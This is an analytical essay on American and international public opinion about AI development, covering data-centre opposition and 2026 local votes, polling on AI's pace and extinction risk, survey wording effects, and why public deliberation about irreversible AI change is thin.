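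Book writers have no shared employer to strike against, and some have gone to court. In 2025 a federal judge ruled in a case against Anthropic that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, but it could still train its models on books it had bought.

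None of these disputes slowed frontier AI much, if at all, and the unions hadn't asked for that. They wanted consent, pay and control over how employers use AI at work. Unions have power because their members can withhold work that a studio needs, but striking screenwriters have no such leverage over a company training a model. The writers' guild reserved the right to object to training on its members' scripts, but its contract with the studios couldn't stop an AI company from using them.

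### What residents object to

Many residents cite electricity bills first. People in several Ohio communities told WVXU that they were already struggling to pay and were afraid of what else they would have to give up. They also worried about noise, pollution, water, and officials who withheld information about projects. Jessica Baker of Conserve Ohio says many residents would still object if a data centre generated its own power, because they fear that gas turbines would give their children asthma, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026).

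Some of the anger is about fairness. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people close their schools and give billions to data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI and complained that the public had little oversight of it. They also want a say in whether anyone may build such a site near them.

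Distrust of technology companies links these local complaints more directly to AI. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, says that blocking a data centre gives people a tangible way to fight back against the industry. People in Ohio who think AI companies have too much power may be able to vote on a data centre, even though they can't vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model.

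The measures are mostly about size, though. A 25-megawatt limit would cover the huge campuses that AI companies want but not most ordinary data centres. It would also apply to a huge site that streamed films. Perry's measure sets noise limits and makes companies that want tax breaks guarantee the jobs and revenue they promise, but a developer who met those conditions could still build a large data centre.

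Residents and people who fear superintelligence would therefore judge the same outcome differently. If Amazon gave up its proposed $2 billion data centre in Sunbury, Ohio, and built it two states away, most of the people who signed the Sunbury petition would have what they wanted, but someone worried about losing control of AI would have gained only a delay. Residents' groups are organised and restrict something AI developers need, but most of them aren't trying to slow AI development. Whether they slow it anyway depends on how much building they prevent.

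### Whether local limits slow AI

These campaigns can arguably slow AI development whatever the campaigners' motives. Companies need enormous numbers of chips to train frontier models, run experiments and serve customers, and the chips need buildings and power. With fewer sites, computing capacity arrives later and is more expensive. Early market reports described by National Law Review suggest that finished and fully approved data centres are already becoming more valuable, because new ones will be harder and slower to bring into use. That would also help companies that already have plenty of capacity, an unwelcome result for campaigners who dislike those companies' power.

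Estimates of how much data center development local opposition has stopped vary widely. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, with six projects blocked and ten delayed. From March to June 2025 it counted another $98 billion, with eight projects blocked and nine delayed, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

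These totals probably overstate the effect of opposition because they include the full value of a delayed project, however short the delay. A $17 billion development near Atlanta, for example, counts in full because the county imposed a 180-day moratorium. Data Center Watch also acknowledges that companies were proposing many more projects, so the totals could rise without opposition stopping a larger share of them.

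Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a much smaller figure. It reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. This count probably leaves out projects that developers dropped before any ban, but other evidence also suggests that building has continued rapidly. Capacity under construction in the United States rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported by CNA.

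By a rough calculation, such a delay might last only about a month. The 2.3 gigawatts are about 6% of 38, and if available computing power grew by 48% every six months, as construction did, it would make up a 6% shortfall in about that time. The delay would be longer if actual capacity grew more slowly than construction, as it may well do, or if local bans kept many future projects from starting. These figures can't reflect the effect of the November votes because they date from before the votes could have had any.

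Developers can also build elsewhere. Baron Fung of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expects them to move projects away from places with restrictions rather than abandon them. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and to Musk's idea of putting data centres in space. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fit under the limits that Ohio's towns have just adopted. A company that still ran short of computing power might cut back its consumer products before its research, which would leave the most dangerous work almost unaffected.

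But moving takes time, especially when developers already wait years for a grid connection, and it gets harder as restrictions cover larger areas. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, but her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national ban. President Trump would almost certainly oppose one, since he says communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

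Texas matters far more than Maine. It accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Analysts expect tighter rules rather than broad bans, and Hinojosa asked for a moratorium only until the state legislature could pass restrictions. If Texas stopped construction for several years, developers would have to find other sites for a large part of what they plan to build, which would be much harder than moving one campus out of Sunbury.

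## What surveys show about public concern and how deep it runs

No country has held a vote on how fast companies should develop AI, so the best evidence of what people want comes from opinion polls. In the United States, most adults say AI is developing too fast, and hardly anyone says it is developing too slowly. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mention technology. These results are compatible, because people who think AI is moving too fast may still care more about other issues when they vote.

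### How many people want AI to slow down

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. The answers were similar, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times.

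September's warnings therefore don't seem to have changed the overall figure much, but they may have divided the parties. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, after President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap may not have grown as much as it appears. If Republicans are starting to follow Trump on this, campaigners could lose the cross-party support they now count on.

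Polls differ on which age group worries most about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too quickly. Young people may well expect more harm from AI but be less concerned about how quickly its use is moving.

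Pew has also asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the following results, the latest from a survey of 3,488 adults.

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
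| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came in the roughly eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Pew changed its wording after the 2021 survey, but that can't explain the jump, because the December 2022 survey already used the new wording. Since the summer of 2023, the share who are mainly concerned has hardly moved, although AI has become far more capable. But some specific fears have kept growing. The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

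### Extinction and superintelligence

Questions about AI in daily life mostly cover things like chatbots and work, so they don't measure fear of an irreversible disaster. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in the autumn of 2026 came closer, with questions about several possible results of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports how many people saw a high risk of each.

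| Possible result | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The third of American adults who saw a high risk of human extinction from AI amounts to roughly 90 million people, but it is hard to know what they meant. The pollsters didn't ask for a probability, so "high risk" could cover both someone who expects humanity to die out and someone who thinks a 2% chance is far too high. People who have just called several other outcomes a high risk may also repeat the answer without much thought. Still, far fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of the other dangers, and 40% of Democrats did so compared with 24% of Republicans.

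In an interview with the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots turn on people. But his biggest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He probably isn't unusual in having heard of the larger danger but worrying more about the smaller one.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked about superintelligence itself in the poll it published alongside its Statement. It surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% wanted development to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep", which is a reason to be careful with the 64%. Converse's work on unstable opinions suggests that many people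 would answer differently if asked again, though not that they would become keener on superintelligence.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the United States, 50% of people were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country and only 16% in South Korea, where many more people had mixed feelings.

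The contrast is larger in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% of respondents agreed, compared with 80% in Indonesia and only 39% in the United States. Ipsos ran the survey online, so its respondents in middle-income countries were more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Some people in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. These problems could explain part of the 44-point gap between China and the United States, but probably not all of it.

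These differences matter to anyone who wants humanity's consent before companies build superintelligence. Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population, and Americans are only about 4% of it. If people in Asia were as enthusiastic about superintelligence as they are about AI products, a worldwide vote might go against the caution that American polls find. But their enthusiasm might not carry over, because people in Asia, like Americans, can enjoy a translation app without wanting a machine that nobody can control.

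### Why so few people call AI the main problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers don't read out a list, and people can name more than one. In *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" drew 1% in both August and September 2026, and had been no higher in any month since March. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

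Even if everyone who named technology also saw a high risk of extinction, they would be only about 3% of the people who see such a risk. The September survey may have been too early to capture the full effect of that month's warnings, but that effect would have had to be enormous to close the gap.

A low score on Gallup's question doesn't prove that people are indifferent. Crime and unemployment also drew 1% each in September, as did the environment, including climate change, after decades of marches and campaigns. The question mostly identifies the few problems that dominate people's lives or the news, and a politician who ignored all the others would soon lose support.

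A November exit poll gave a very different impression, with 56% of voters calling AI data centres a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the issue mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports on the network's own exit poll, notes that data centres weren't the most crucial issue.

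The 56% is well below the figures for some other subjects. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of corruption. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, followed by democracy.

Much of the difference comes from what pollsters ask people to do. An October NBC News poll, mentioned in Reason, asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60% chose the cost of living and 39% chose jobs and the economy.

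| What people had to do | When in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the main problem without a list | September | 1% named technology |
| Choose the most important issue | October | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Pick the top five issues | November | AI was not among the six most popular, the sixth of which drew 30% |
| Say how much AI data centres affected their vote | November | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

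Voters who rate issues one at a time don't have to choose between them. Suppose every voter gives the cost of living nine out of ten and data centres six, and calls anything above five a major factor. All of them would call data centres a major factor, even though none would name them as their main concern.

A list also reminds people of things they wouldn't have thought of. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in an experiment published in 1987. They asked one random group of Americans to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than 3% mentioned energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legal abortion or pollution. They gave a second random group those four problems as a list, with the option to name something else, and 60% chose one of the four. Because the groups were random, the list must have produced nearly all of the difference.

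Only 3% put the issue first, but Reason fairly points out that nobody would have named data centres at all in 2024. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity prices, and a voter angry about that may well tell a pollster that the main problem is the cost of living. Reuters (2026) reports a June poll of 4,531 people in which 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. The figures for concern about prices therefore probably include some concern about AI. They are much less likely to include concern about losing control of AI, since cheaper electricity would not relieve it.

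Reason also mentions a commentator's comparison, posted the day after the election, in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. That counts against the idea that the issue won votes. However, candidates in difficult districts may have been more likely to run such advertisements, and many Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

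People's answers to poll questions about data centres may reflect their feelings about AI as well as about bills. A University of Texas poll of 1,200 voters in August found that 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 30% supported one. In CBS News' *New polling on data centers*, Jim Henson, who directs the university's polling project, says the issue now draws out unease about AI and hostility to large corporations. CBS's exit poll fits his explanation. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

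Salience can also change quickly. In December 2025, a poll described in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) suggested that most people were paying little attention to data centres and that opinion could still go either way. By June, 57% of respondents in the Reuters poll said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and only 14% were happy to have one. Within a year of Aton's article, voters in ten states had backed limits on data centres. AI risk could become a voting issue just as fast, but voters could see data centres and the bills they blamed on them, whereas they can't see a future loss of control over AI until it is too late.

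### How wording and sponsors change the answers

Surveys often find the largest majorities for caution when the wording of the question makes caution hard to reject. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% of 2,123 adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". This answer combines going slowly with getting AI right, which few people would oppose, so respondents who chose it for the second part are still counted as wanting AI to slow down.

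Leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. In the other Fox News poll, voters could also say that AI was moving at the right pace. Three in ten gave that answer, while six in ten said it was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly.

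If views were the same in both polls, removing the middle option added about 20 points to caution and 14 to speed. The comparison is rough because the polls were separate and the questions differed in other ways, but it suggests that a quarter of the people who chose "careful" had no great objection to the current pace. A company that tests its models thoroughly could also claim to be careful without going slowly.

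The Fox News question mentioned China, and the cautious answer still won four to one. That is evidence against an assumption American politicians often make, that voters will stop wanting caution once somebody mentions China. Two questions about data centres give a better idea of how much difference China makes. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), which covered 2,585 registered voters in June, 62% wanted local governments to be cautious about new data centres and 24% wanted governments to encourage them for the sake of jobs, tax revenue and the digital economy. The same voters were also asked whether data centres weren't worth the strain or the country needed more of them for national security and competition with China. The Center Square reports that 54% chose the first answer and 29% the second.

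The sceptical side's lead fell from 38 points to 25. China can't fully explain the drop, because it is easier to agree that officials should be cautious than that data centres aren't worth having. Among Trump voters, 41% chose security and competition. The argument about China evidently persuades some people, but it didn't produce a majority for going faster in either pair of answers.

Poll sponsors can get the majority they want without making up results. In December 2025, two groups published polls on whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws. Demand Progress, which opposes such a ban, surveyed 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight the ban. Building America's Future, a conservative group, surveyed 1,000 registered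 voters. *Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025) reports that 53% preferred a single national standard and 33% preferred to let each state set its own.

A voter who wants strong national rules, and wants to keep state rules until those arrive, would give both sponsors the answer they hoped for. Demand Progress asked about blocking state rules, which might leave people with no rules at all. Building America's Future asked people to choose between one set of rules and fifty, so respondents could assume that some protection would exist either way. Each group could then tell Congress that most of the voters it polled supported its position.

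Demand Progress also found that 61% of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed the bar. That is weak evidence about how they would vote. People can say this about almost anything and still vote for the candidate because the alternative is a Republican.

A poll paid for by an advocacy group can still be accurate. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, found that 72% of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as Vox reported. In a YouGov poll from May 2026, 71% of respondents said AI was advancing too fast. The institute's result has held up well, and the broad preference for a slower pace doesn't depend on who asks, though the size of the majority varies by 10 or 20 points depending on the question.

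### Trust in companies and government

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

The small change in the total conceals a large swing between the parties.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
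|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Between 2024 and 2026 the presidency passed from a Democrat to Trump. People's answers seem to have depended partly on who was in government, so a new president could reverse the figures again without doing anything about AI. Trust in companies has also split along party lines, perhaps because Trump has sided openly with the industry. About six in ten people remain sceptical of government whichever party is in power. In the other Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in federal regulation, a figure that has changed little since 2023.

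Voters don't agree on who should oversee AI instead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. The industry came first even though 82% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll said they didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. This may be because supporters of government oversight were split among three options, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

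About eight in ten adults want the government to make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about two-thirds doubt that it can regulate AI effectively. These views are compatible, but they complicate the case for trusting elected governments. Most voters want the government to act, roughly as that case would predict, but they doubt that their current government is capable of it.

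These polls don't show whether people want referendums or citizens' assemblies, though campaigners for public consent might use the results to argue for them. The overseers listed in the polls were the industry, Congress, the states and the president, and people who distrust all of those might also distrust an assembly of citizens chosen by lot.

### What people would give up for caution

Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should slow down, and none of the questions about pace mentioned higher prices, later medical treatments or a worse chatbot. A politician can reasonably conclude that most Americans would rather be careful with AI. But there is little evidence that many of them would put AI above the cost of living when they vote, and almost none on how much they would sacrifice for a slower pace.

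The public does have something to lose. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, against 49% who said it was bad. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so around six in ten users felt they got more done. A pause that left today's systems running would preserve these benefits but delay any that new systems might bring. A law that made existing tools slower or more expensive would test people's caution much more.

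Researchers could measure these trade-offs with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two policies whose details vary at random. One policy might pause training for a year, delay new medicines by six months and bind China as well. The other might last three years, cause no delay to medicines and leave China free to continue. After enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each detail raises or lowers support. If each year's delay to medicines reduced support for a pause by 4 points, and leaving China out reduced it by 12, people would on average be treating China's participation as worth about a three-year delay to new medicines. Negotiators could use such an estimate far more easily than another poll in which two-thirds of people say that AI is moving too fast.

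## Why public deliberation about irreversible change is thin

About a third of American adults see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. Very few can have discussed with others whether anyone should take that risk, in a setting where their conclusion might affect a decision. They may think taking part isn't worth the time and effort. The danger may become clear only when it is too late to act, or it may feel too remote to think about. People may believe that nobody can stop AI, or they may have nowhere to discuss it. These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. Paying people to attend a citizens' panel would help if the time and effort keep them away, but it would do little for people who think the outcome is fixed.

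### The cost of taking part

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it. His *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the group campaigning for it, and his dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes, so he has good reason to keep his money. Economists call someone who takes a benefit without contributing to it a free rider, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives clean air as another case. Olson thought that larger groups are harder to organise, and avoiding extinction would benefit everyone, the largest possible group.

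Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a person values an hour of her time at 10, whether she spends it reading, at a meeting or writing to a politician. A policy that slightly lowers her risk of dying in a distant catastrophe is worth 10,000 to her, and her hour has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the decision. Keeping a data centre away from her house is worth 20,000 to her, and in a small town her hour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping that decision.

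| | Benefit if she succeeds | Chance that her hour tips the outcome | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant catastrophe | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Local data centre | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The hour she spends on the catastrophe is worth a thousand times its expected return, while the hour she spends on the data centre returns twice its worth. The stakes differ only by a factor of two, so nearly all the gap comes from her chance of affecting the outcome. In dollars, 10,000 isn't unreasonably low, because American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes removing a 0.1% chance of death worth about $10,000.

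Olson's argument predicts a lot of activity over data centres and very little over extinction, which is roughly what has happened, as the near-unanimous local votes of November 2026 suggest. It also predicts that frontier developers and their investors, on the other side, can organise easily, because there are only a handful of developers. When two firms would gain equally from a subsidy, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, whereas each of a million equal beneficiaries would get a millionth.

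Large groups can still act if they have what Olson called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has helped. Unions have used picket lines and rules that make membership a condition of the job. PauseAI has nothing like this, and it can't deny a safer future to people who didn't help. It can offer friendship and some social pressure, which Olson thought could work in small groups and in federations of them. This is another reason for PauseAI to invest in local branches.

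Studying an issue also takes time, and Anthony Downs pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to do it when one vote almost never changes the result. Understanding the arguments about AI risk takes many hours, so a busy person may sensibly stop at the headlines.

But the calculation in the table counts only the person's own gain. Suppose the same policy is worth 10,000 to each of eight billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of securing it is then worth 80 million in total, so the hour is worth spending for anyone who cares about a stranger at least an eight-millionth as much as about themselves. Most people surely care more than that, and most still do nothing. Either they think their chance of securing the policy is far below one in a million, or something other than the lost hour is holding them back. Olson's argument also doesn't easily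 explain why millions of people vote in national elections that one vote won't decide.

### Learning about the effects too late

The British scholar David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

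The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, and that they lose this choice as equipment, investment and habits build up (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). AI is well into that process. Leach cites a McKinsey figure that around 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose, and many of them would resist a rule that took it away.

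If Collingridge was right, we would expect the public to start arguing about a technology only after its effects appear. The jump in concern after ChatGPT's release and the sudden unpopularity of data centres fit this pattern. People learned late how dangerous cars were, but they could still add seat belts and speed limits. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people would have no chance to add safeguards like these.

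More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned in a very short statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and three colleagues organised the statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on 13 July 2026. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

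Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures within days. It also quotes John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". Cochrane was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Korinek and Cochrane were each describing a real half of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can easily correct, which would count heavily against building anything that might escape control.

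Timing is a weak explanation for the public's absence, though, because economists, senators and company executives face the same uncertainty about the future and discuss it constantly.

### Distance and very large harms

Psychologists use the term psychological distance for the sense that something is far off in time or place, affects other people, or may never happen. Extinction caused by AI feels distant to most people in at least two of these ways. Waging Nonviolence argues that a future where machines surpass people is too hard to imagine, "literally and emotionally", and that most movements need a dramatic event to make a danger feel close, as Chernobyl did for opponents of nuclear power.

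People are also bad at responding to the size of a harm. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

People also seem to overlook permanence. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity needed to prevent its own extinction, but they didn't see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but left survivors who could recover. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. This is awkward for advocates of public consent, who base much of their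 case on the special importance of irreversible changes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found something similar for AI in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants reasonably rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But when asked how large the impact would be if each occurred, they rated both kinds about the same. A pollster's essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), also reports that voters tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

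People can still think extinction is possible. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked small online samples about extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

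Coleman and colleagues then tried to get people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. In one experiment, they first asked participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This gave them a smaller disaster to compare with extinction, and the median probability they required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. In another experiment, participants were given a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the chance of a harm by its size. Neither the question nor the lesson made people give extinction more priority over everyday problems, and the lesson lowered their estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

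Making a risk vivid may work better. In two experiments for *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI system to imagine a long-term risk as an episode in their own lives. This made the risk feel closer than a scenario written by experts did, by more than a third of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Attitudes to policy shifted by about half a standard deviation on satellite security, but by much less on science funding. Neither topic was AI, and feeling closer to a risk is very different from discussing it with anyone.

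*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion about AI at Harvard. The median audience member put the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development at 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. These people were clearly able to engage with the subject, though an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, and a shift in opinion after a talk doesn't show that the new opinion is better.

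Another idea is that people facing too many remote dangers stop thinking about them. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this "existential fatigue" but doesn't measure it. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest otherwise. Headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe and didn't consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms.

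### Believing that nobody can stop it

Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that societies can go through enormous technical changes that nobody chose. Many people make narrow decisions to invest, buy or install something. The results combine in ways that none of them intended, and everyone else adapts. Winner called this technological drift. A belief that technology moves by itself makes drift more likely, because people see no point in debating something they expect to happen anyway.

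Leach analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that this belief was common. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses who treated AI as unstoppable also warned that regulation could hold it back. The two claims can be consistent, however, since one country might be able to cripple its own industry without being able to stop anyone else's. That is why people who call AI inevitable so often go on to describe a race.

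*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people on every side tell stories in which AI's path is already set. Enthusiasts use these stories to reject regulation, people who fear extinction use them to demand centralised control, and some critics of the industry conclude that reform is futile. If this is right, campaigners who describe doom as almost certain may be discouraging the people they want to recruit.

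There is less evidence that the public shares this fatalism. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on using fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. When the panel discussed technology in general at its first workshop, a minority felt powerless, and one of them said "you can't stop it anyway". According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of American adults feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their own lives, and 61% want more control. That question was about personal use, so people may have been thinking of customer-service bots and search results rather than superintelligence.

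Coleman and colleagues asked a more relevant question, about who could meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction if they wanted to. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who could reduce the risk | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Governments | 5.78 |
| For-profit companies | 4.87 |
| Social movements | 3.99 |
| Non-profit organisations | 3.90 |
| Influential individuals | 3.89 |
| Typical citizens | 3.04 |

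In a separate sample, 92% said humanity could do something to lower the risk at least slightly, so most people don't seem to regard the outcome as fixed. They think governments and companies could change it, but that people like themselves mostly can't. They may be right about who decides. Voters in Ohio had plenty of reasons to feel powerless against technology companies, but they turned out when they had a vote that counted.

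### Nowhere to take part

An American town normally has to hold a public hearing before it rezones land for a data centre, but a company doesn't have to hold one before it trains a more powerful model. Outsiders usually hear about the model only when the company announces it after training. Companies also write the principles that govern their models' behaviour. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that a small team at Anthropic wrote the new "constitution" it published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the tens of millions of people who talk to it.

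Governments sometimes ask the public about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three of these consultations and found that few people responded. The last column compares the paper's counts of respondents with each country's population.

| Country | Subject | Comments | Roughly one for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Responsible AI | 510 | 50,000 people |
| Colombia, 2024 | A national plan for adopting AI | 73 | 700,000 people |
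| United States, 2024 | Models with published weights | 326 | 1 million people |

The American consultation concerned the publication of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Publication is irreversible because once a company releases the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. The government asked the public nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and advertised them mainly through an official register and speeches at Washington think tanks. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments. Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the final report to show how these comments had affected it.

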